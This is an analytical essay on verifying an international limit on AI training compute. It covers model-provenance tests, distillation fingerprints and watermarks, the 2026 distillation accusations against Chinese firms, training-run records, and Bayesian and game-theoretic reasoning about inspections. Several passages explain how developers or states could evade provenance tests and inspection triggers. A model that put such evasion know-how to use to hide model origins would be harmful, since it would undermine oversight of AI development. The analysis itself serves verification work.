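The draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, so it matters whether a developer started from an existing model. If inspectors have the weights of both models, they can compare them directly. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, while two models that started from different random numbers have weights that don't match. This comparison is probably the best test that weights allow. A state can disguise a copy by reordering the model's internal units, which does not affect its answers, and then training it further. Inspectors can check for reordering, but enough further training could hide the copy's origin.

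Comparing weights cannot reveal distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. The two models need not share any weights, so investigators have to look for similarities in behaviour. For example, the owner can plant a fingerprint, a hidden pattern in the original model's answers on some subject, and look for it in suspected copies. The experiments in *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) used 1,000 questions to train each copy, with varying shares of school mathematics, the subject that carried the fingerprint.

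| Mathematics questions among the 1,000 | Fingerprinted answers to 100 mathematics questions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 57 |
| 100 | 78 |
| 400 | 89 |
| 800 | 93 |

Under the test, 22 fingerprinted answers count as proof of copying, so fifty mathematics questions were enough to detect a copier. None of the copies showed the pattern on 100 general questions, which suggests that false alarms are rare. But a copier who avoided mathematics escaped detection. An owner could plant fingerprints in several subjects, though it would have to do so before the copying began.

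A watermark, a slight statistical preference for certain words, can also pass from one model to another trained on its output. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), researchers trained a smaller model on 40,000 passages written by a watermarked model, and the smaller model picked up the watermark. They also trained a comparison model on text from an unmarked version, and the watermark test wrongly flagged it slightly more often than the intended 1 per cent. Even at exactly 1 per cent, an inspectorate that tested 200 innocent models would have an 87 per cent chance of accusing at least one. *WoE Wrote It?* sensibly recommends using such comparison models to set the threshold.

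Some tests do not need the owner to plant anything in the model. *Stemma* (2026) presents one that requires detailed access to the original model but only written answers from the suspect model. It assumes that the suspect's provider has not altered the model or filtered its answers to evade the test. That assumption is reasonable when a company is checking whether a customer has broken a licence, but a government hiding a violation would do those things. *Blackbox Model Provenance* also warns that methods that compare the similarity of two models' outputs can be unreliable.

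Against an uncooperative state, a clear match with a secret fingerprint would be strong evidence of copying, provided the accuser could show how rarely models that were not copied match it. Finding no match would prove very little.

### The charge against six Chinese companies

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a public advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The dispute shows how much public evidence can establish without access to the accused company's records, although it is not about a training limit.

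The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory lists which models each company used and describes fraudulent accounts, resellers that strip out identifying data, and systems that switched to another route when a provider blocked one. The advisory also accuses Moonshot of using 18 American models to train two versions of Kimi, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. It is much more cautious about the Chinese government's role, claiming only that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness".

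Much of the evidence companies have disclosed comes from their own account records. Lawfare reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counted 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Such records can show that someone collected answers in bulk, but an accuser needs further evidence to show that the answers were used to train a particular model. It is also harder to prove a company was involved when the customer is a middleman abroad. Hindustan Times' *Is China Stealing American AI?*, a guide by a Wall Street Journal reporter, notes that lawyers expect conclusive evidence to be hard to gather for this reason.

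Investigators also cannot tell from the volume of copying how much it contributed to a model's abilities. If each of Anthropic's 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of a 15-trillion-token training run. That would be a negligible share of the general training but a lot of data for fine-tuning, which can change a model's abilities considerably.

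In the earlier dispute over Kimi K3, outsiders could check the accusation against public release dates. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable 5. A Moonshot employee replied that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 had appeared on 15 July, which left 15 days to train a frontier model. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes this reply and reports that other specialists complained about the lack of evidence. The timing is a strong argument against K3 being mainly a copy of Fable, but it doesn't rule out some late fine-tuning on Fable's answers or years of copying from earlier models.

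K3 also sometimes introduced itself as Claude. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found in a statistical analysis that this happened in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's Russian news report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. But *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes claims to be DeepSeek when users ask in Chinese. The same post describes an experiment in which open models were fine-tuned on a teacher's answers to 1,000 everyday questions, with every mention of a model or company removed. The models still often identified themselves as the teacher. So a false name may well be a sign of distillation, but a developer might also produce one by accident, by training on web pages full of Claude's writing. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*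 describes another test, in which K3 did not take on Claude's voice even when told to be Claude.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed that American officials had found "watermarks" from American models in many Chinese systems. These could have been the best evidence of all, but the Treasury did not explain what they were, according to Dir.bg's *Дистилацията на AI модели не обяснява успеха на китайския Kimi K3*, a Bulgarian report that draws on TechCrunch. Nobody outside the government can judge the claim without the false-alarm rate and the results for models not derived from American ones. The yellow rain investigators also asked the public to trust a laboratory finding without proper controls.

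Moonshot promised to release K3's weights by 27 July. A distilled model has weights of its own, so there was little reason to expect the release to clarify K3's origin, as The Insider suggested it might. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of buying servers with Nvidia chips that the United States restricts, and of using others in Thailand. That charge would be easier to check, because inspectors could look for the servers.

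China denied the accusations. In July, its Commerce Ministry said they "lack any actual evidence" and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET). After the September advisory, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning attributed China's progress to self-reliance and told Washington to stop "making false accusations" (Rozen and Vicens, 2026, *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology*). As with the alleged nuclear test, the denials carry little weight, but the complaint about missing evidence had some merit.

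Public evidence gives reasonable grounds to suspect that Chinese companies collected American models' answers on a large scale. The evidence is much weaker on how much those answers contributed to the companies' success, and weaker still on the Chinese government's role. A neutral body could better estimate the answers' contribution if the American companies let it examine their account records and test their watermarks on models of known origin.

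The agencies also advised American companies to subtly alter their answers to customers they suspect. If those alterations appeared in a Chinese model, they would link the model to the account, which account records alone cannot do. However, The Next Web points out that customers suspected by mistake would unknowingly receive worse answers.

### Records made while the model trains

Because weights reveal so little after training, researchers have proposed collecting evidence during it. Shavit (2023) set out the basic scheme in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Each chip would occasionally record a hash of the weights held in its memory, and the developer would keep the checkpoints, data and settings. Inspectors could later pick a stretch of the run, repeat it from the preceding checkpoint and see whether they arrived at the next one. Shavit also wanted governments to track chips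 from the factory, so that nobody could train on chips outside the system.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes ways to catch a developer who invents a training history. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, and this advantage then partly fades. An inspector can therefore check whether each checkpoint shows this effect on the data that the developer claims to have just used. The developer must also fix the random choices used in training in advance, so that it can't search for choices that make a false history fit. In the paper's experiments, these checks caught every attack then known from research on proving training histories, but a government would presumably invent new ones.

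Inspectors can use this kind of record to tell the two 70-billion-parameter models apart. Repeating 1 per cent of the shorter run takes about 5.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 41 hours on 100 H100s at the speed assumed for the power estimates. Inspectors should always repeat the last stretch, and any others in which the weights changed unusually fast, rather than choosing purely at random. Suppose a developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, declared only the first 1.4 trillion in 100 equal stretches, and passed off the final weights as the result of the last one. A random check of ten stretches would miss the lie nine times out of ten, but repeating the last stretch would expose it.

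More recent designs add independent evidence of what the chips did. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* both rely on hashes of the data that enters and leaves a cluster. In the working draft's design, the other side picks some hashes to check, and the host feeds the matching data into a sealed computer room inside its own data centre. Separate machines trusted by the host, the other side and a third party repeat the computation. Nothing leaves the room unless their results agree, and normally the only thing that leaves is confirmation that the record checked out.

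The draft distinguishes between the ways a check can fail. If the host cannot produce data that matches a hash, the check fails outright. If repeating the computation gives a different result, the record may be false or there may be a technical fault, and the parties have to investigate. Small differences can arise innocently because computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. For the repeated computation to match exactly, the host must record the type of chip, the software, how it divided the work and how many requests it processed at once.

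The system does not have to catch everyone. In the draft's reasoning, cheating stops being worthwhile once

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating.

If a state would lose five times as much by being caught as it could gain by cheating, a 20 per cent chance of detection is just about enough to deter it. This does not hold if the state would lose little by being caught, as North Korea found in 1993.

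None of this is ready. The draft leaves open how an investigation would work, and its network devices would have to handle far more data in a training cluster than in one that only runs models. Baker and colleagues add that nobody can reliably detect code and data designed to fool a check that repeats only part of a run. They expect that states will be able to evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

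Cryptography may eventually remove the need for a shared computer room. A zero-knowledge proof lets a host prove that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the model. In one demonstration described in the working draft, proving a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model took 803 seconds on one chip. A thousand such checks would take about nine days, which may be acceptable for random sampling. But the demonstration proved that a model ran, which is simpler than proving how it was trained.

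### Copies, deletion and late discovery

Proving that a model came from a forbidden run does not show that inspectors have found every copy. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under two minutes. The host may have made a dozen copies before the investigation began, and an encrypted copy looks like random data.

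Inspectors can check that particular machines no longer hold the model. The working draft describes a method in which they fill a machine's memory with random data that cannot be compressed, then request the contents of randomly chosen locations within a strict time limit. If the machine returns the correct data in time, it has no room left for anything else. This would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a few hundred chips and hours for their built-in drives, though some drives have spare capacity that may be hard to erase. The method cannot detect copies stored elsewhere, and no government can prove that it has deleted its last copy of a model.

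Seizing the chips would not undo the violation either, because the 70-billion-parameter model could run on two H100s and the draft agreement lets anyone keep up to sixteen unregistered. A state would still need a large data centre to serve millions of users, so a late finding could limit how widely it used the model. But the finding would come too late if the danger lies in a few experts using the model, for example to design a weapon.

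If the parties wait for a finished model, they will have to act on weaker evidence than they hoped for and have less to gain from acting. This is a strong argument for investigating early, while the chips are still working and the parties can stop the run. Early investigations will disturb more innocent operators, so the parties should begin by demanding records, which is a small burden on honest operators if the agreement already requires them to keep those records.

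### When the records are missing

If states have a duty to keep records, accusers may treat every gap as proof of guilt, as happened with Iraq. Baker and colleagues mention two ways to deal with a state that will not cooperate: presume that it committed the underlying violation, or define the refusal as a separate violation. The second is fairer because the parties then act only on what they can prove.

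The agreement can also make missing records more informative by making innocent losses rare. Suppose that 1 per cent of operators are cheating, that a cheat fails to produce a requested record half the time, and that an honest operator has lost it 2 per cent of the time. The chance that an operator with a missing record is cheating is then

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.20.

Suppose the agreement requires a second copy in another building. If the two copies fail independently, an honest operator loses both 0.04 per cent of the time, and the chance that an operator who can produce neither is cheating rises to 93 per cent. That figure is too high if one software fault could destroy both copies, so inspectors would have to investigate how the records were lost before relying on the figure.

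An honest operator can also clear itself if it still has the checkpoint from before the gap, along with the data and settings. It can repeat the missing part of the run and show that the result matches the hash inspectors already hold. An operator that used the missing time for a forbidden run could not produce a match by repeating the work it had declared. The parties could give the operator a few days to try, with its chips under observation, before drawing any conclusion from the gap.

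## A suspected data centre worked through with numbers

The arithmetic for missing records also works for a whole investigation, in which an estimate rises or falls as evidence arrives. In the hypothetical case below, an inspectorate monitors 500 large data centres, one of which is secretly training a forbidden model. In a year, the monitoring flags 90 per cent of violating sites and 2 per cent of complying ones. All the figures in the case are invented, but the number of data centres is realistic, as Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 worldwide above 10 megawatts.

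### Eleven flagged sites

| | Sites | Expected flags |
|---|---|---|
| Violating | 1 | 0.9 |
| Complying | 499 | 10.0 |
| Total | 500 | 10.9 |

The inspectorate should expect about eleven flags, and the chance that any one flagged site is the violator is 0.9 / 10.9, or about 8 per cent. The system catches 90 per cent of violators, but this chance is much lower because there are so many innocent sites that even a small error rate produces ten false alarms. If 50 of the 500 sites were cheating, a flagged site would have an 83 per cent chance of being a violator.

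Rival governments are likely to disagree about the base rate, which is the share of sites that are violating before anyone looks at the evidence. The example assumes that one site is definitely cheating. The host's ambassador might put the chance that any site is cheating at one in ten, in which case a flagged site has less than a 1 per cent chance of being the violator. Both governments could accept every instrument reading and still differ by a factor of nine on that chance.

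*Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text in academic publishing, recommends allowing a verdict of "insufficient evidence", because most guesses of guilt are wrong when violations are rare. It also recommends that each report state its prior assumptions and list any missing evidence. Both recommendations suit an arms control inspectorate. At 8 per cent, the inspectorate should accuse nobody and ask all eleven operators for their records.

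### A whistleblower and some missing chips

A technician at one of the eleven, site 212, now reports that the site is training an undeclared model. The inspectorate thinks that 30 per cent of violating sites would produce such a report, compared with 3 per cent of complying ones, where a technician might misunderstand lawful work or hold a grudge. The likelihood ratio is therefore 10. To update an estimate, analysts convert the probability into odds (the chance that the site is violating divided by the chance that it isn't) and multiply:

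new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Auditors then fail to trace several thousand chips that the operator says it scrapped. Innocent operators lose track of chips too, so the inspectorate gives the shortfall a likelihood ratio of only 5.

| Evidence about site 212 | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a violation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| Monitoring flag | 45 | 0.09 | 8% |
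| Whistleblower | 10 | 0.90 | 47% |
| Missing chips | 5 | 4.5 | 82% |

The last step is valid only if the two reports are independent. Suppose the technician never saw any training, and inferred it from the same scrapping records that the auditors later checked. The shortfall then adds no new evidence, and the estimate should stay at 47 per cent. An analyst who multiplies the odds by 5 anyway expects 18 out of 100 such sites to be innocent, when the true number is 53.

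Even a suspicion that the reports share a source greatly weakens the evidence. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the audit only repeats what the technician already knew, the likelihood ratio of the shortfall drops from 5 to about 1.4, and the estimate rises only to 55 per cent. Investigators would therefore often learn more by tracing a report's source than by collecting another report like it.

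### An inspection that finds nothing

Suppose inspectors visit after the whistleblower's report but before the audit, when the estimate is 47 per cent. Their methods would find a real violation 60 per cent of the time, and they find nothing. The estimate falls to

(0.47 × 0.4) / (0.47 × 0.4 + 0.53) ≈ 0.27, or 27 per cent.

After the clean inspection, site 212 is still more than a hundred times as likely to be the violator as a site picked at random, although the host will claim that the inspection cleared it. The accuser should admit that its case is now much weaker. When the auditors report the missing chips, the estimate rises again to 64 per cent. The order of the inspection and the audit makes no difference, since a clean inspection after the audit would have lowered the estimate from 82 to the same 64 per cent.

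A second inspection that found nothing would reduce the probability from 27 per cent to 13 per cent, provided its chance of detecting a run did not depend on why the first had found nothing. If the operator had deleted the logs, a second search of them would also find nothing. The second inspection should therefore use a different method, such as interviewing staff.

### When to inspect and when to punish

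An inspection is worthwhile if

probability of a violation × chance of finding it × benefit of finding it > cost of inspecting.

The cost of a visit includes the secrets the host might lose and the inspectors' time. If finding a violation is worth 50 times that cost, the left side for a flagged site is 0.08 × 0.6 × 50 = 2.4, and the visit is worthwhile. An unflagged site has about a 0.02 per cent chance of being the violator, so the left side is about 0.006, and a visit is not worthwhile unless it serves another purpose, such as deterrence. The inspectorate could therefore visit all eleven flagged sites and stay within the draft agreement's limit of twenty challenge inspections a year.

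Punishment needs a different rule because it can do serious harm to an innocent party. If p is the probability of a violation, acting is better than holding back when p × harm of inaction is greater than (1 − p) × harm of wrongful action. Rearranging gives

p > harm of wrongful action / (harm of wrongful action + harm of inaction).

The harm of inaction is the extra harm from not taking this step when a milder one is still available. Only the ratio of the harms in each row of the table affects the result.

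| Response | Harm if site 212 is innocent | Extra harm of holding back if it is guilty | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off its chips for a week | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Stop chip deliveries to the country | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Bomb the site | 50 | 1 | 98% |

With the estimate at 64 per cent after the audit and the clean inspection, the inspectorate should order the temporary shutdown and keep investigating. The evidence does not justify stopping deliveries, much less attacking the site. The threshold for force is normally far higher than for an inspection because bombing an innocent site kills people and probably ends inspections in that country, while a needless inspection wastes a few days. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar sequence for ambiguous evidence, starting with requests for clarification, then focused investigations, temporary pauses and finally partial penalties.

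The 64 per cent is the chance that somebody at site 212 broke the rules. The chance that the government was responsible is lower, because a company could be hiding the run from its own regulators. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers and host governments to report violations. Both could reasonably be expected to notice a violation before foreign inspectors do, so a failure to report would be evidence of complicity. It would not prove complicity, because a careless regulator may also fail to report.

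### If a missed run could be a catastrophe

Suppose a government believes that missing a forbidden run would be 1,000 times as harmful as bombing an innocent data centre. The threshold for bombing then falls to 1 / 1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. That is below the base rate of 0.2 per cent, so the rule would justify bombing all 500 data centres before the monitoring had flagged any of them.

There is a serious argument for a threshold well below the ones courts use. Criminal courts can demand near-certainty because a guilty defendant who goes free usually does limited harm. If a training run might kill billions of people, a government that waits for the same certainty accepts an enormous expected loss to avoid a much smaller one. People already reason this way when they evacuate a building after a bomb threat that is probably a hoax.

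But an evacuation is easy to reverse, so it is a better precedent for a shutdown than for an air strike. The figure of 1,000 also holds only if every forbidden run would cause a catastrophe. If only one in a hundred would, the expected harm of inaction is 10 times that of a wrongful strike, and the threshold rises to 9 per cent. If a week's shutdown would prevent nine tenths of that harm, leaving the strike to prevent only the remaining tenth, the threshold rises to 50 per cent.

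A wrongful response can also cause a catastrophe. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models an agreement between two countries to pause advanced AI development. In its illustrative example, the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both countries pause, 20 per cent if one secretly resumes, and 40 per cent if both race. A country that answers a real violation by restarting its own programme therefore doubles the risk from 20 to 40 per cent. It still prefers to restart, because it would otherwise lose its share of control over the technology. After a false alarm, the same response would quadruple the risk from 10 to 40 per cent. These percentages are assumptions, but a strike on a nuclear-armed rival also risks catastrophe, and counting that risk could push the threshold for force back above 90 per cent.

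The low threshold is therefore convincing for shutdowns and other reversible measures. For force, the threshold depends on numbers that nobody can measure, and a government that wants to attack can always choose numbers that permit it. A hard case remains if the host refuses a shutdown and the run is about to finish. The milder options are then gone, and for anyone who accepts the 1-in-100 estimate, the threshold for force is again 9 per cent unless the risk of war is large. A treaty could make this case rarer by giving inspectors the means to switch the chips off themselves.

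### How the chance of inspection affects compliance

The calculations for site 212 assume that its guilt or innocence is already fixed, but a state decides whether to cheat partly by considering how the inspectorate will respond. Mathematicians study this with inspection games, models in which an inspector decides how to check and the inspected party decides whether to comply, each anticipating the other's choice.

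*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) starts with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. A passenger who thinks only about money will pay if the fare is less than the fine multiplied by the chance of a check. With a fare of 3 euros and a fine of 60, inspectors need to check slightly more than 5 per cent of trips. Munich's treasurer complained in 1997 that the fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. But if inspectors had checked every passenger, everybody would have paid and there would have been no fines. Likewise, an arms inspectorate that never finds a violation may be succeeding in deterring them.

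For arms control, Avenhaus shows that a state will comply if

chance of missing a violation < 1 / (1 + gain from cheating / penalty if caught).

If inspectors visit every flagged site, they catch a violator 0.9 × 0.6 = 54 per cent of the time. That is enough to deter a state if the penalty for being caught is more than about 85 per cent of what it would gain by cheating. If the agreement also requires a whistleblower's report before any inspection, the chance of catching a violator falls to 16 per cent, because only 30 per cent of violations lead to such a report. The penalty then has to be more than five times the gain. A stricter standard of evidence for inspections therefore makes cheating both harder to discover and more attractive.

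False alarms also weaken deterrence if they lead to penalties. A country with 499 complying sites is practically certain to have at least one of them falsely flagged in a year. If the other parties punished it for any flag, it would be punished whether or not it cheated, and would have little reason to comply.

Avenhaus points out that if a state always complied, checking it would produce only false alarms, and the inspector would be tempted to stop. The state could then cheat safely. His solution is for the inspector to commit credibly to checking every time, at a false-alarm rate announced in advance, which makes complying the state's best response. This is a good argument for writing the rate of inspections into a treaty instead of letting a council decide each time whether an inspection is worthwhile.

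The detection rate that deters cheating may still be too low to protect anyone if deterrence fails. In Gan's example, a country values keeping the agreement at 2.5, cheating successfully at 3.2 and being caught, which leads to an open race, at 1.0. Cheating stops being attractive when the chance of getting caught in time reaches

(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32 per cent.

If the country cheats anyway, it succeeds 68% of the time. Parties that think a single successful violation could be catastrophic would want a much higher detection rate.

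Gan also shows that the time available for detection shrinks during the pause. Both countries keep adding chips, so the later a country starts cheating, the faster it can catch up. In his calibration, the lagging country would need 12 months to catch up if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after one year and 5.7 months after two. An inspectorate that took ten months to gather evidence would be fast enough at the start but too slow before the first year was over. Gan assumes, however, that every finding is true, and he acknowledges that false findings could make agreement harder.

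### Random visits

When the number of inspections is fixed, the host can count the visits and tell when none are left. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel 2014) studies a game in which an inspector spreads a few inspections over a longer period and can catch a violation only while it is happening. If there is one inspection in three months and the penalty equals the gain from cheating, von Stengel's formula gives a probability of one quarter for a visit in the first month, one quarter for the second and one half for the third. If the inspector commits to these probabilities, the host complies until the visit and can cheat safely afterwards.

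Under an annual limit, a state that has just received its last permitted inspection knows it cannot be inspected again until the new year, and could use that time for a covert training run. Drafters could avoid this by restoring each inspection twelve months after it is used, rather than the whole allowance on a known date, and by keeping a few visits in reserve. The problem is also smaller at declared sites, where inspectors can use logs to discover a run that has already finished.

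Random visits are a poor way to find a single violating site. If inspectors choose 20 of the 500 sites, they have a 4 per cent chance of including it. Random sampling works much better when a violation involves many sites. If a state split a training run among 25 of the 500, a random selection of 20 would have a 65 per cent chance of including at least one of them. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) proposes random sampling for finding nuclear warheads in large groups of satellites, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency relies on the same statistics.

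Random visits also protect informants. If inspectors went only where they had a tip, the host would know from any visit that someone had talked, but it could not be sure if half the visits were random.

### Accusations made for advantage

A rival government might accuse site 212's operator because it believes the charge, or because an inspection would slow down a competitor. The value of an accusation as evidence depends on how often the accuser would make it falsely. Suppose a rival accuses 90 per cent of the violators it discovers, but also accuses innocent sites 30 per cent of the time when it sees an advantage. Its accusation has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the probability of a violation at a flagged site from 8 to 21 per cent. If the rival falsely accused only 5 per cent of innocent sites, the ratio would be 18 and the probability would rise to 62 per cent. Penalties for bad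 faith can therefore make honest accusations more persuasive, as long as they don't also deter sincere accusers.

Other governments usually cannot tell how reliable the accuser's intelligence is. *Attacking a Nuclear Facility with a Noisy Intelligence and Signal Disruption* (Biran, Ma and Tauman, 2019) models a country that refuses inspection and a stronger enemy that must decide whether to attack based on an uncertain signal. Only the enemy knows how precise the signal is. A council voting on such intelligence would not know its likelihood ratio, because only the accuser would have that information.

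Requiring several governments to agree reduces the risk of a false charge but lets more violators escape. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) analyses this trade-off for alliances deciding whether to retaliate. In its model, a coalition that needs two votes out of four retaliates against about 92 per cent of real attacks, averaged over most of the cases. To see the other side of the trade-off, suppose each of four governments recognises a violation 80 per cent of the time and wrongly sees one 20 per cent of the time.

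| Votes needed out of four | Violations confirmed | Innocent parties condemned |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 97% | 18% |
| Three | 82% | 3% |

Two votes would be reasonable for an inspection and three for a penalty, provided the governments judge independently. If four allies all rely on one intelligence service, their votes are closer to one independent judgement than to four.

### Triggers that need no accuser

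An agreement could also let the monitoring system trigger inspections. Leklem and Maheshwari propose this for a future AI treaty organisation in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* A global network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with measurements that operators volunteer. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so that no government would have to accuse another. Inspectors would also visit to investigate anomalies, at a member's request, or routinely at the most important facilities.

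Their proposal came out of a two-day online event held in April 2026 by the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament institute at Uppsala University. According to the centre's *AMC Data*, more than 20 teams took part, working with its data on arms control agreements. Leklem and Maheshwari counted 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties. In treaties between two parties, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of the mechanisms. In treaties with more members, an international body did the inspecting in 47 per cent.

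A second study, *Who Watches?* by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, found a sharper pattern in the provisions for challenges. International bodies conduct 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in its data, although they account for only 21 per cent of all the mechanisms. (This study counts 31 agreements, not 33.) Drafters have evidently tended to prefer neutral inspectors for hostile situations. But both studies counted treaty provisions, which does not show how often anyone used them or whether they caught any cheating.

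In *Trust but Quantify*, a third team (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) scored treaties directly on the strength of their verification. START I got 58.7 points out of 100, the Open Skies Treaty 36.5 and the Biological Weapons Convention 18.8. The team concluded that drafters should prioritise deep access and triggers, but they had chosen to give both extra weight in the score. They also measured triggers by whether states can delay or reject an inspection, so START I's high score is not evidence for letting instruments trigger inspections. The INF Treaty scored 53.7, and Russia apparently violated it after its inspections had ended.

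Leklem and Maheshwari's main historical argument is that challenge inspections go unused when a great power protects the violator. They give no figures for this, and it does not explain why nobody has requested a chemical challenge inspection against a state without such protection. The test-ban monitoring network, which they take as a model, detects tremors automatically, but a government would still have to request an inspection and win 30 votes. Automatic triggers for challenge inspections would therefore be largely untested.

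The theory of inspection games supports automatic triggers better than the treaty data do. An automatic trigger is the kind of public commitment that Avenhaus recommends, because the inspector cannot lose interest or give in to political pressure. It would also make inspections routine. If inspectors visited about ten innocent sites every year, the host would have no reason to treat a visit as an insult, and the accuser would not stake its reputation on the result.

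But the host would adapt to a fixed trigger. *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021) examines detectors for checking naval reactors from outside, where the host may vary the distance to the reactor to hide its power level. Because the inspectors must keep false alarms below 5 per cent, the host can choose an arrangement that forces them to set a high alarm threshold, which makes a real diversion of nuclear material harder to detect.

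A state with data centres could cause false alarms deliberately by running lawful jobs in patterns that look like forbidden training. To keep false alarms at 2 per cent, the inspectorate might then have to accept a detection rate of 50 per cent instead of 90. A rival could also trigger an inspection of an operator by renting its chips and using them suspiciously. The inspectorate should therefore publish how often it inspects and how often it is wrong, but keep the exact trigger secret from operators. Experts from both sides would have to audit the trigger, or each government would suspect that the other had designed it.

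Leklem and Maheshwari leave open how to calibrate the triggers, which may be the hardest part. Suppose the inspectorate tests its system on 100 sites that it knows to be innocent and gets two false alarms. Statistically, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 7 per cent. A flagged site's chance of being the violator would be 23 per cent at the lower rate but only 2.5 per cent at the higher one. At the higher rate, the system would also flag about 36 sites a year, far more than the draft's limit on inspections allows.

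The detection rate is harder still to measure, because nobody has a collection of known covert runs. The parties could stage some by having volunteers try to hide training runs from the inspectorate under rules agreed beforehand. Daley recommends tests of this kind and publishing confidence intervals with the results. If the system caught 45 of 50 staged runs, the confidence interval for the detection rate would run from about 79 to 96 per cent. That estimate would cover only the methods the volunteers tried, and a government might have better ones.

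Until such tests exist, an automatic trigger should lead only to a demand for records and a short visit to count chips. Access to code or an order to switch off the chips should require evidence from a different source. The parties would also have to repeat the tests whenever operators adopted new chips or training methods, since a system calibrated on H100s might flag every site that replaced them.
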